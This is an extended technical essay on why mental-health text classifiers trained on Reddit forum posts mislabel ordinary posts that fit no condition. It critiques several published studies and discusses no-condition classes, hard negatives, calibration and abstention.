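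Real networks sometimes come close to this ideal. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on data increasingly different from the training data. As the difference grew, the outputs moved closer to the best constant answer, which for an ordinary classifier is each class's share of the training data. One of the networks was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on Amazon reviews. They also found a likely reason in image networks, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants largely determined the output.

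In Kang and colleagues' experiments with images, a standard classifier always chose a label, however unfamiliar the input became. It tended to become less confident as inputs became less familiar, but Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including inputs that someone had altered on purpose to mislead the network, and they do not yet know in general when the pattern holds. Most of the inputs still belonged to one of the known classes, as a blurred photo of a car does, so the results may not carry over to a post that fits none.

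### Confident labels on unfamiliar text

Networks can also be highly confident about out-of-domain text, which is text of a kind absent from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that this can be extreme in ReLU networks, a common type whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the top logit and the others keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the top class a probability of 73%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. Confidence therefore approaches 100% as the input moves away from the training data.

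The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. It does not apply to posts either, because RoBERTa reads a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a post can't be scaled up indefinitely. In the classifier design that Ji and colleagues used, the added layer also contains a tanh function, which keeps its results between −1 and 1, so the logits can't grow without limit. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict what a Mental-RoBERTa classifier will do with a post about football, but it is still a good reason not to treat a high probability as a sign that the input is familiar.

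In experiments, the confidence of fine-tuned encoders only partly separated the kind of text they were trained on from unrelated text. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained several models to label film reviews as positive or negative, then gave them unrelated text, including newsgroup posts about motorcycles and computer hardware. When a review and an unrelated text were picked at random, RoBERTa was less confident about the unrelated text 89% of the time. The figure for a bag-of-words model was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, so pretraining helps a good deal. But RoBERTa's confidence on the two kinds of text overlapped, so a cut-off that caught 95% of the unrelated texts would also have thrown out 43% of the genuine reviews.

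Text on a neighbouring topic is harder to reject. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa and four other encoders to recognise ten kinds of banking request and held back five similar kinds for testing. The encoders were often about as confident on the held-back requests as on the kinds they were trained on, and training RoBERTa on more examples raised its confidence on the held-back ones. The researchers then hid the words that the confusing requests had in common. With five words hidden, RoBERTa still labelled "i … to … what day i … to … my water …" as a question about a bill's balance, with a probability of 0.84.

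In mental health data, the held-back requests correspond to hard negatives, which resemble positive cases but aren't, such as a post about ordinary grief or a relative's illness. These posts share much of their vocabulary with the forum posts, so the classifier is more likely to confidently mislabel them than posts about football.

A classifier can give a confident answer even when the words don't form a coherent sentence. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) reports that BERT-family models gave the same answers, still with high confidence, after the researchers sorted a sentence's words into alphabetical order. Li and colleagues tested BART, a related model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A cut-off set to accept 95% of the familiar examples also accepted more than 92% of examples from QNLI, a dataset that pairs questions with sentences.

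*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on health text that is closer to the present case, although it used large language models. The researchers added accounts of unrelated symptoms, such as migraine, to a task with six classes and measured how evenly the models spread their probabilities. A perfectly even spread over six classes scores 2.58 bits, and an even split between two scores 1. Probabilities taken from the models' logits scored between 1.0 and 2.1, so the models still gave some classes higher probabilities than others when none was right. Even a nearly uniform spread would produce a label if the developer chose the class with the highest probability.

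### Sigmoid outputs and missing negatives

A sigmoid treats each logit separately:

$$\sigma(z_k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

For post A in the first table, this gives 0.88 for depression, 0.73 for anxiety and 0.62 for mentalhealth. For post B it gives 0.0003 for depression and less for every other label. The outputs don't have to sum to one, so a developer can assign every label that scores above 0.5. Post A then gets three labels and post B gets none. This seems to solve the forced choice, and it also suits people with more than one condition.

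Sigmoid outputs can all be low, but whether they are low for a post about gardening depends on the training data. Suppose every training post comes from one of the seven forums and is labelled with that forum's name. The depression output then learns to separate r/depression from the other six, and its ideal value is $P(\text{depression} \mid x, K)$, the same number that softmax estimates. With Kim and colleagues' class shares, an ideal sigmoid classifier would give an uninformative post 0.53 for depression, just above the cut-off. Kim and colleagues' six sigmoid classifiers were also trained without posts from outside these forums.

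Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2025) came close to isolating this problem in *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned two encoders with sigmoid outputs, ModernBERT and a multilingual BERT, to recognise questions about law, finance and health, using no training text from outside those fields. They then tested the encoders on seven other collections, including general trivia, questions about machine learning, and abusive comments in English, Danish and Slovak. A text counted as rejected if all three fields scored below 0.99, which is a very lenient test, yet each encoder rejected only about 20% of the outside texts on average. Neither rejected any of the 128 questions about machine learning, and ModernBERT accepted more than 97% of the Slovak comments as law, finance or health.

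A classifier trained without negative examples won't necessarily find a condition in every post. In the same study, a simple bag-of-words network with the same kind of outputs, training data and cut-off rejected 91% of the outside texts. This seems to contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, whose bag-of-words model did far worse than RoBERTa. Part of the explanation may be that they measured whether confidence was lower on outside text than on familiar text, whereas Šléher and colleagues used fixed cut-offs. An encoder that gives 0.999 to outside text and 0.9999 to familiar text would do well on the first measure and fail the second. Without negative examples, the training data don't determine how a classifier should treat outside text, so the result depends on the type of network and the details of its training.

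The table separates the two causes.

| Outputs | Training data without negatives | Training data with negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over conditions only | Every post gets a condition | Every post still gets a condition, though training can make the probabilities more even |
| Softmax with a no-condition class | Training pushes the extra class's logit down on every post, because it is never the right answer | The classifier can learn to answer "no condition" |
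| One sigmoid per condition | All outputs can be low, but no training post teaches the classifier when they should be | The classifier can learn to keep all outputs low |

Only two of the six combinations give the classifier both a way to return "no condition" and examples of when to do so. How well it learns this depends on which negative examples the developer chooses.

### Why the test score looks fine

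Classifiers are usually tested on posts from the same forums as their training posts. *Early Detection of Mental Health Issues Using Social Media Posts* (Bin Saeed and Ahmed, 2025) used 701,809 Reddit posts, labeled by mental health forum, and its classifier was 74.55% accurate on validation data from the same collection. Every post in that data had a correct label among the classifier's options, so the score doesn't measure what the classifier does with a post that fits none of them.

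Suppose someone runs this classifier on 1,000 posts from a general forum, 50 of which express one of the listed conditions. If it does as well on those 50 as it did in validation, it labels 37 of them correctly. It assigns the wrong condition to the other 13 and some condition to each of the 950 posts that express none. Its accuracy on the general forum is therefore 3.7%, even though its validation accuracy is unchanged.

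High accuracy on the classes a model was trained on does not ensure that it will reject texts that belong to none of them. Šléher and colleagues' two encoders were about 99.9% accurate on law, finance and health, while the bag-of-words network that rejected most texts from outside those fields was only 84% accurate. Testing the three models on those fields alone would have favored the encoders.

Test examples that belong to none of the classes expose the fault, but accuracy is an awkward measure for them because the classifier can't give the correct answer. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of scanned documents in 16 categories, measures confidence instead. Its models were never trained to answer "other", so the audit checks whether they are at least less confident on documents that belong to none of the categories.

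### "Soft labelling" with only the top label

Husnic and colleagues call their procedure for labelling comments from r/unitedkingdom "soft labeling". In machine learning, a soft label usually means the whole set of probabilities, such as 51% depression, 19% anxiety and so on. Husnic and colleagues computed these probabilities with softmax but kept only the most probable condition for each comment. This is an ordinary hard label, so a comment at 51% counts the same as one at 99%.

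Keeping all seven numbers would have preserved the uncertainty between conditions, but a comment that shows no condition would still have added one full case to the totals, split between several conditions, because the seven numbers sum to one. Husnic and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes no allowance for such comments and propose adding a general label in future work. The model labelled most of their comments "depression". If its training data had class shares like those in Kim and colleagues' data, we would expect it to label uninformative text this way. But real distress about the lockdown could have produced the same result, and the labels alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

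## What happens when such a classifier is run on ordinary posts?

Husnic and colleagues studied how the first months of COVID-19 affected the emotions and mental health conditions that people in Britain expressed online. They gave each of 111,317 comments, posted by 6,229 users in r/unitedkingdom between 2 March and 4 July 2020, the label that the public seven-class model scored highest. The model labeled most of the comments "depression", even though r/unitedkingdom is a general forum where people mostly discuss news and daily life.

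They then compared an average week with weeks that had a notable event. "Anxiety" usually dipped on Sundays, but it rose faster than usual in the week of 23 March, when the government announced the lockdown. "Schizophrenia" spiked around 22 April, the date they give for the end of the first restrictions. "Depression" was lower than usual in the week of 15 June, when shops reopened. Their paper's title refers to "self-disclosure", but the model can label a commenter "schizophrenia" even if the commenter hasn't disclosed anything.

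### Do the reported changes hold up?

Husnic and colleagues also report "no significant difference" between the daily proportions of the seven conditions. This is hard to reconcile with the weekly changes unless the weekly charts show numbers of comments rather than proportions, and the caption of the depression chart does refer to "frequency". The number of comments peaked around the start of the lockdown and fell as restrictions eased. If the model labels 60% of comments "depression", a day with 2,000 comments produces 1,200 such labels and a day with 500 produces 300. The rise in "anxiety" in March and the fall in "depression" in June may therefore show only that people commented more in March than in June.

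The claim about schizophrenia is the weakest. Husnic and colleagues attribute the spike to a rise in agitation, but agitation is not among the model's seven labels or the nine emotions in their dataset. The date is also doubtful. The Independent's timeline confirms that non-essential shops in England reopened on 15 June. But the lockdown was still in force on 22 April, and England's first general easing came on 13 May, so a spike in April can't have been a response to it.

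Chance could easily produce a spike in a rare label. The comments span 125 days, with an average of about 890 comments a day. If the model labels 2% of them "schizophrenia", the average is 18 a day, and random variation alone would move the daily count between about 10 and 26. The real variation is probably larger, because one long thread can supply dozens of similar comments.

Nobody compared the labels with human judgements of the comments. The only accuracy figure for the seven-class model comes from its model card and was measured on other posts. In a second experiment, Husnic and colleagues used the encoder's numerical representation of each comment to predict its emotion. Accuracy was 38.9% with Mental-RoBERTa and 35.5% with plain RoBERTa. This experiment didn't use the condition labels, so it can't show whether they are right. A program, rather than human readers, had assigned the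 emotion labels by adding up emotion scores for the words in each comment.

### Could a constant error leave the trend readable?

The best defence of this kind of study is that a trend doesn't require accurate labels. Let $\pi_t$ be the share of comments in week $t$ that really express anxiety. The classifier labels a share $s$ of these "anxiety", and it gives the same label to a share $f$ of all other comments. The share of comments labelled "anxiety" is then

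$$q_t = s\,\pi_t + f\,(1-\pi_t) = f + (s-f)\,\pi_t$$

As long as $s$ and $f$ stay the same and $s$ is larger than $f$, the measured share rises and falls with the true one. For example, with $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.15$, if the true share of anxious comments doubles from 4% to 8%, the measured share rises from 17.6% to 20.2%. Both measured shares are far too high, and the measured increase is only 2.6 percentage points instead of 4.

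The value of $f$ changes when the topics change, because it is an average over everything else that people write about. In the invented example below, 50 out of 1,000 comments express anxiety each week. The only difference is that more people discuss illness and hospitals in the second week, using words that are also common in r/Anxiety.

| Type of comment | Share labelled "anxiety" | Week 1: comments | Week 1: labelled "anxiety" | Week 2: comments | Week 2: labelled "anxiety" |
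|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses anxiety | 80% | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| About illness, expresses no anxiety | 30% | 200 | 60 | 600 | 180 |
| About anything else | 10% | 750 | 75 | 350 | 35 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 175 | 1,000 | 255 |

The measured share rises from 17.5% to 25.5%, although the true share stays at 5%. That is about three times the increase that a real doubling of anxiety produced in the previous example. With a forced choice, the other six labels must together lose 8 points. If they all came from "depression", a researcher could report a national rise in anxiety and fall in depression that week, although the only change was that people were talking about hospitals.

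Words can also change their meaning while the topic stays the same. *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022) examines this for estimates of depression during the pandemic. In 2020, "panic", "isolated" and "vulnerable" took on new uses. Someone who wrote that they had isolated for a week might have been lonely, or might have been following the rules because they had a cough. Small changes to a classifier's vocabulary could reverse the estimated trend in depression while barely changing its test score. Published studies of Reddit had already differed on the direction of the trend, and one reported a rise of more than 50%.

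The same ambiguity affects earlier work on the pandemic. *Monitoring Depression Trend on Twitter during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reports that depression signals increased "as people talk more about COVID-19". The increase could reflect distress or the effect in the table. *Temporal Mental Health Dynamics on Social Media* (2020) used a better design, with a classifier trained to separate people with a stated diagnosis from a control group. It detected a rise in depression at Christmas, which the team had expected from other research. This is somewhat reassuring, although Christmas also changes what people write about. The team declined to claim that lockdown measures had caused the changes they saw in 2020.

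A researcher who assumes that the classifier's error rate is the same in every period has to check this by having people read a sample of posts from each period and comparing the error rates. Husnic and colleagues have no such sample.

### Nine symptoms in 1.3 million tweets

Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar (2026), in *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptoms*, checked a classifier's labels on ordinary posts and found that around nine in ten were wrong. They wanted to compare how people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and people with autism express the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression. They took 1,282,437 tweets, which could be about anything, from the timelines of 792 people who had publicly stated a diagnosis, 622 of ADHD and 170 of autism.

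Their classifier was a fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa with nine sigmoid outputs, one for each symptom. The team trained it on sentences from ReDSM5, a collection of Reddit posts in which a licensed psychologist had marked symptoms sentence by sentence. They removed the collection's 427 annotations marked as negative for a symptom, which left 965 training sentences, each expressing at least one symptom. All nine outputs can be low, but the training data contained no examples of text for which they all should be low.

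On 207 held-out sentences the classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.90, but each of these sentences expressed a symptom too.

In the first version of the study, from July 2026, the team removed irrelevant tweets with a separate natural language inference model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The model scored each tweet on whether it implied that a depressive symptom was present, and the team kept the 474,415 tweets (37%) that scored at least 0.5. Mental-RoBERTa then labeled 369,300 of these as expressing at least one symptom. If these labels were right, 29% of everything these people tweeted expressed a symptom of depression.

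For the revised version, the team compared the output with what the tweets expressed. In two small samples with human-reviewed labels, this baseline pipeline had a precision of 0.13 and 0.09. The symptom classifier contributed little. In a larger sample, 7% of the tweets that passed the filter expressed a symptom, compared with 9% of those that Mental-RoBERTa then labelled with one.

The classifier made errors with high confidence. Rizwan and colleagues mention high symptom scores for "sports banter" and paraphrase several other tweets so that nobody can search for the writers. A reply pointing out that it was not even 11am yet scored 0.991 for sleep problems. A message wishing everyone a lovely day, with a kind word for anyone who had been having a rough time, scored 0.998 for depressed mood. "11am" is a reasonable clue to sleep problems if the classifier can only choose among symptoms,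 such as guilt or appetite problems.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many labels would be wrong if a classifier had to assign a condition to every post in a general forum. The filter kept about 39% of the tweets from which the larger sample came and missed almost none that expressed a symptom, so about 3% of all the tweets expressed one (0.39 × 0.07 ≈ 0.03). If the share were also 3% in r/unitedkingdom, about 108,000 of the 111,317 labels would be on comments that showed no condition. The true share could be quite different, because the tweets came from people with ADHD or autism and the team looked only for symptoms of depression. But most of the labels could be right only if more than half of the comments showed a condition, which would be extraordinary for a general forum.

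### Raising precision from a tenth to a half

Rizwan and colleagues kept the symptom classifier but replaced the filter with two models run in sequence. First, a different general-purpose classifier removed tweets with almost no sign of relevance. Then Qwen3-8B, a small language model that the team ran on its own computers, labelled each remaining tweet "yes" or "no" for whether its author might be describing their own experience of a symptom. The prompt included ten invented examples, among them a joke about Arsenal losing, for which the right answer was "no".

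The team also made the classifier's cut-offs stricter. Each symptom already had its own cut-off $t$, chosen on Reddit sentences, and they moved each one 90% of the way towards 1:

$$t' = t + 0.9\,(1 - t)$$

This raised the cut-off from 0.60 to 0.96 for sleep problems and from 0.825 to 0.983 for depressed mood. The table shows the effect of each change on two samples of 500 tweets. Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, assigned the reference labels here by following written coding rules.

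| Filter | Cut-offs | Precision, sample 1 | Recall, sample 1 | Precision, sample 2 | Recall, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Original | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Old | Stricter | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| New | Original | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| New | Stricter | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

Stricter cut-offs alone roughly doubled precision, and the new filter alone raised it considerably more. A cheerful greeting that scored 0.998, for example, clears even the stricter cut-off, so another model has to remove it first. The final pipeline kept 61,340 tweets, or 4.8% of the total, compared with 29% before.

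On the human-reviewed tweets, the final pipeline's precision was 0.48 in one sample and 0.59 in the other, so about half of the tweets it labels still express no symptom. In one of them, someone was "crying" because something was the best thing ever.

Even these figures are uncertain. The human-reviewed set contains only 150 tweets, 75 from each sample, and the pipeline had flagged 40 of each 75. With only 40 flagged tweets per sample, a precision near 0.5 has a margin of error of at least 15 percentage points. The team also chose its settings using the same samples, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new tweets.

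The reference labels are shaky too. The study's first author coded the 150 tweets without seeing Claude's labels and found a symptom in 74, while Claude found one in 38. They agreed on 64% of tweets about whether any symptom was present. Given how often each of them said yes, chance alone would produce agreement on about 50%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was therefore only 0.28:

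$$\kappa = \frac{0.64 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.28$$

The first author then reread the 71 tweets with any disagreement, including those where the two had named different symptoms. The final decision followed Claude's label in 47 cases, the original human label in 17 and neither in 7, leaving 50 tweets with a symptom. Someone applying the rules more generously would have counted more tweets as correct. The baseline pipeline performs poorly under any plausible reading of the tweets, but whether the final one is right 40% or 60% of the time depends partly on who judges them.

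### How the errors changed the findings

The revision also provides a test of the constant-error defence, this time comparing two groups of people instead of two periods. In the first version, Rizwan and colleagues reported six robust differences. Problems with thinking, sleep, appetite and fatigue were more prominent in the ADHD group's profiles, while suicidal thoughts and loss of interest were more prominent in the autistic group's. A difference counted as robust if it pointed the same way at five filter settings and appeared in at least 90% of 1,000 random resamples of the users at each setting.

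With the improved pipeline, only two differences met the revised study's criteria for stability. Autistic users used more language about suicidal thoughts, and users with ADHD used more language about cognitive problems. The difference in suicidal language was about twice as large as with the baseline pipeline, and the difference in loss of interest disappeared. Labelling errors had hidden part of the first difference and may have created the second. Resampling the data a thousand times could not reveal this because every resample contained the same kinds of mislabelled tweets.

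The error rates also differed between the two groups. Measured against Claude's labels, the final pipeline's precision was 0.47 for users with ADHD and 0.29 for autistic users in the first sample, and 0.42 and 0.33 in the second. The team calculated how inflated the higher group's scores would have to be for each difference to disappear: 4% for sleep problems and 14% to 18%, depending on the method, for suicidal language. The finding on suicidal language is therefore stronger, but still far from secure when precision differs this much between the groups. The cognitive finding has a further problem, since people with ADHD may just be describing their ADHD when they write that they can't concentrate.

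### Classifiers that miss most cases

Classifiers don't always flag too many posts when run on unfamiliar text. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) fine-tuned four encoders on 35,556 posts labelled depression, anxiety, stress or "normal", then ran them on 6,257 general Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets. The results below leave out one encoder whose earlier training had included the Reddit comments.

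Pall and Yadav measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random text that belongs to a class than to a random one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC across the four classes fell from about 0.98 on familiar posts to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit and about 0.60 on Twitter. On Reddit, the classifiers labelled most comments "normal". RoBERTa labelled comments "depression" about one-seventh as often as it had on the familiar posts, and its recall for depression fell by 83 percentage points. On Twitter, it was overconfident: it classified about 46% of tweets correctly, with an average confidence of roughly 97%.

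Length probably explains part of the drop. The training posts averaged 118 words and the Reddit comments 13.5, so a classifier trained on long first-person accounts had much less text to work with.

The reference labels are a bigger reason for caution. No one had judged whether these comments and tweets expressed depression. The datasets recorded emotions, and Pall and Yadav counted sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment in the Reddit comments as "depression". A comment expressing disappointment with a football result therefore counts as depression, and a classifier that labels it "normal" is marked wrong. They also tried other groupings of the labels, found similar drops, and concluded that the grouping did not cause them. But every grouping treated emotions such as sadness and anger as signs of a condition, so this check couldn't reveal the problem.

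The team also trained each classifier further on 625 of the labelled Reddit comments. This small sample raised RoBERTa's AUC on the rest from 0.63 to 0.86. However, RoBERTa had learned to predict emotion labels that the team had renamed as conditions.

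## Does adding a "no condition" class or letting the model abstain solve the problem?

Husnic and colleagues suggested adding a general label for comments that fit none of the conditions. Several teams have built classifiers with such a class, and it often has the highest test score. But that score depends heavily on which posts the developers chose as examples of "no condition", so it is less reassuring than it seems.

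### A neutral class that is easy to recognise

In *multiMentalRoBERTa*, Islam, Fields and Madiraju (2025) fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa to sort posts into stress, anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), suicidal thoughts and "None". For "None", they collected 706 posts from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, and r/todayilearned, where they share facts. The classifier recognised 68 of the 71 "None" test posts, and its F1 on this class was 0.971.

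Even before the classifier was given any labels, a clustering algorithm, which groups texts by similarity, put 694 of the 706 neutral posts in the same cluster, out of six. Posts about depression and posts about suicidal thoughts were much harder to separate, with about half of the former and 70% of the latter sharing a single cluster.

The contrast is so easy that the classifier can succeed by recognising the topic. A question about why the sky is blue mentions no doctors, sleepless nights or unhappy marriages, so the classifier can rule out "None" for any post that mentions one of them. It doesn't have to learn how a depressed person's post differs from one by someone whose father has just died. The bereaved person's post looks far more like the depression posts than like a question about the sky, so the classifier will probably label it as a condition. Posts in the two neutral forums also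 tend to begin with "ELI5" or "TIL", and Islam and colleagues don't mention removing these tags.

One of the datasets from which they took depression posts also contains harder control posts, which they left out. These come from forums about breast cancer and about family and friendship, where people write about their own troubles.

The team also tested the classifier on data from eRisk 2025, a shared benchmark, by asking only whether it answered "depression". Recall was 0.86 and F1 was 0.699, which implies a precision of about 0.59:

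$$\text{precision} = \frac{F_1 \times \text{recall}}{2 \times \text{recall} - F_1} = \frac{0.699 \times 0.86}{1.72 - 0.699} \approx 0.59$$

For every 50 depressed cases in the eRisk data, the classifier found 43 and wrongly flagged about 30 others. Its precision for depression was therefore about 0.6, compared with 0.90 on the team's own test data. Part of the drop may come from a different share of depressed cases in the eRisk data, but the classifier still raised many false alarms despite having a neutral class.

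Islam and colleagues also trained a version without the stress class. Precision for suicidal thoughts fell from 0.775 to 0.729, and they suggest that the stress class had been absorbing borderline cases. The evidence for this is thin. The first version labeled 89 test posts as suicidal, 69 of them correctly, and the second labeled 96, 70 of them correctly. Retraining alone could produce the six extra false alarms. The test set also changed, because the team removed its 227 stress posts along with the class. A real forum would still include posts from stressed people, and the second version would have to give those posts one of its remaining labels.

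### Sports, jokes and mental health groups

Murarka, Radhakrishnan and Ravichandran (2021), in *Classification of mental illnesses on social media using RoBERTa*, also added a "None" class to five conditions and defined it as the absence of any mental illness. When Arif, Ameer and Bölücü (2024) reused the data, each of the six classes had 248 test posts, so "None" made up a sixth of the test set, whereas it would make up nearly all the posts on a general forum.

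In *Mental Multi-class Classification on Social Media*, Hasan, Saquer and Zhang (2025) compared six conditions with a control class from r/Confidence, r/Politics, r/BicycleTouring and r/Sports. RoBERTa reached an F1 of 0.992 on the control posts. The team argues that mixing several subjects reduced the influence of topic, but politics, cycling and sport are still different topics from ADHD or schizophrenia. They measured differences in word use on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The control posts were about 0.41 away from each condition, while the conditions were only 0.18 to 0.23 from one another. Control posts were also shorter and contained more links.

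Only r/Confidence, a self-improvement forum, is likely to contain many posts about personal difficulties, and the team reports no separate score for it. Two of the authors also labeled 1,050 posts without relying on the classifier, and their labels matched the dataset's about 93% of the time, compared with about 95% for RoBERTa's. A classifier that guesses a post's forum slightly better than careful readers may be using clues that have little to do with mental health.

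The neutral class was a little harder to identify in *MIRoBERTa* (Sao and Lim, 2024), which used posts from r/Jokes, r/love, r/productivity and r/happy. The best F1 on that class was 0.907. Posts about love or getting work done are closer to the emotional language of the condition forums, which may explain the lower score. Topic still helped a good deal, as "banana" and "billionaire" were among the words that most strongly pushed the classifier toward "None".

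Atapattu, Herath and colleagues (2022) set a much harder test in *EmoMent*. They collected 2,802 posts from Facebook groups about mental health in Sri Lanka and India. Three postgraduates in clinical psychology labelled the posts and marked about a quarter as "irrelevant", such as thank-you notes, group rules and general questions about mental illness. Because all the posts came from the same kind of group, the classifier could no longer rely on the difference between a mental health forum and a sports forum.

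| Classifier | Source of the neutral posts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Confidence, politics, cycling and sports forums | 0.992 |
| Islam and colleagues | Forums for explanations and facts | 0.971 |
| Sao and Lim | Forums for jokes, love, productivity and happiness | 0.907 |
| Atapattu and colleagues | The same mental health groups as the other posts | 0.76 |

The first three scores are for the neutral class. The last is for separating relevant from irrelevant posts, and the paper does not specify which of those two classes the score is for. The datasets also differ in size and language, and Atapattu and colleagues had only about 2,000 training posts. Even so, it makes sense that the score is lowest where a post's topic helps least in telling the classes apart. Their classifier had trouble with posts that asked for general information or gave advice, whereas human readers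 agreed closely on which posts were irrelevant.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 posts on a general forum show a condition, in line with the 3% estimated earlier from Rizwan and colleagues' tweets, and the classifier finds 29 of them. Hasan and colleagues' RoBERTa assigned a condition to only 1.1% of control posts. If the classifier matched that rate on the other 970 posts, it would raise 11 false alarms and its precision would be 73%, much higher than with a forced choice. But suppose 100 of those 970 posts are about grief, bad days at work or a friend's illness, and the classifier mislabels half of them. It then raises about 60 false alarms, and precision falls to 33%.

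### Choosing harder examples

Posts like those 100 are hard negatives, and a useful no-condition class needs plenty of them. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of post | Example | Why it is easy to mislabel |
|---|---|---|
| Grief | "Mum died in May. I still cry most nights." | Sadness and lost sleep are also symptoms of depression |
| Venting | "This job is killing me. I'm done with everything." | Exaggeration sounds like despair |
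| Fiction | "Nothing mattered any more, she wrote, and closed the diary." | The feelings belong to a character |
| Joke | "My therapist needs a therapist after today." | The vocabulary comes from treatment |
| News | "Suicide rates among farmers rose again last year." | The topic matches one of the classes |
| Advice to others | "Give the sertraline a few weeks, it's slow to start." | Drug names are common in posts about depression |
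| Recovery | "Two years since my last panic attack!" | The symptom is in the past |

A developer can't collect these posts by forum name, since many advice and recovery stories appear in r/depression itself. People have to read and label them using a written rule, because the right label sometimes depends on what the classifier is for. The recovery post shows no current symptom, but a researcher looking for people who disclose a past condition would want to find it. Atapattu and colleagues counted posts about somebody else's problems as relevant, so a post about a sister's depression is a positive example in their data. A platform that wants to offer help to the writer would need to label that post negative.

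Some developers still discard all negative examples. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) started from collections that included posts labelled "Normal" and "non-suicide". They kept only posts that fitted anxiety, depression, schizophrenia or suicidal ideation, so their classifier has only those four classes and cannot label a post "none".

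### What "no condition" can mean

The "no condition" class can defensibly mean only "no sign of a listed condition in this text". Murarka and colleagues define it as the absence of any mental illness, which goes much further than their data can support. Hasan and colleagues similarly describe their control group as people without diagnosed conditions, but they report no check that the people posting about cycling had no diagnosis.

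Many people who write neutral posts will have a mental health condition. Islam and colleagues cite an estimate that one in eight people worldwide had a mental disorder in 2019. If the same were true of the people who wrote their 706 neutral posts, about 88 of those posts would have come from someone with a disorder. The "None" labels on these posts are still correct if they describe the text, since a fact about volcanoes shows no sign of anxiety whoever posts it. If "None" is meant to describe the writer, about 88 training labels would be wrong, and training could not correct them because the posts contain no evidence of the error.

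Atapattu and colleagues rightly told their annotators to judge only what a post explicitly said. A classifier trained on such labels still can't establish that someone is well, so a service that used it to decide who doesn't need help would be misusing it.

### Withholding a label

Even a carefully built no-condition class covers only the kinds of text that its developer thought to include. Abstention is meant to handle the rest. The classifier scores how reliable its top label is and gives no label when the score is below a cut-off. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) describes the trade-off between coverage, the share of cases that get an answer, and risk, the average loss on those cases, which for labels is usually the error rate. A higher cut-off lowers coverage and should lower risk, if low-scoring labels are more often wrong.

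The simplest score is the largest softmax probability. A developer might label a post only if that probability is at least 0.8. This needs no extra training and removes many posts that fall between two conditions. But no cut-off can separate post C from post D in the earlier example, because both scored 57% for depression, although only post D was likely to show a condition.

Temperature scaling tries to make the probabilities more honest. After training, the developer divides every logit by a number $T$ before applying softmax:

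$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer picks the $T$ that best fits a held-back set of labelled posts. Values above 1 make the classifier less confident. With $T = 2$, post A's probability for depression falls from 51% to 31%. The top label always stays the same. Scaling also doesn't fix the problem with post B, whose logits were all 10 lower than post A's, because its probability also falls to 31%.

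When temperature scaling works, the classifier is calibrated, so about 70% of the labels it assigns with 70% confidence are correct. Boulila and colleagues applied it to three encoders, including Mental-RoBERTa, averaged their probabilities and then scaled the average again. On test posts from the same collection, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.33 percentage points. However, 85% of these posts were about suicidal ideation and only 75 posts were about schizophrenia, so the small average gap is little evidence of good calibration on schizophrenia posts. On posts from a different Reddit dataset, the combined classifier was overconfident, and the right temperature was above 1 instead of below 1. A temperature chosen on one collection can therefore be wrong for another, in a direction that isn't known in advance.

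### Teaching or measuring unfamiliarity

A developer can also show the classifier unrelated text during training without giving it a class of its own. For each of these background texts, training rewards an even spread of probabilities over the $K$ conditions:

$$L = L_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x)\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{labelled}}$ is the usual loss on labelled posts, $B$ is the set of background texts and $\lambda$ controls how much they count. With seven conditions, a post about gardening should get about 14% for each, so a cut-off will easily reject it. The method depends on the background text resembling what the classifier will meet later. If that text consists of encyclopedia articles and sports reports, it will give the classifier no more examples of grief than r/todayilearned did.

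Open-set methods are designed to recognise unfamiliar text without needing examples of it. OpenMax, a well-known one, first computes the average logits for each class from training examples that the classifier labelled correctly. It then fits a statistical distribution to the distances of the examples furthest from each average. When a new post is unusually far from a class, OpenMax reduces that class's logit and moves the difference to an extra class called "unknown". The final softmax includes this class, so the classifier can predict "unknown".

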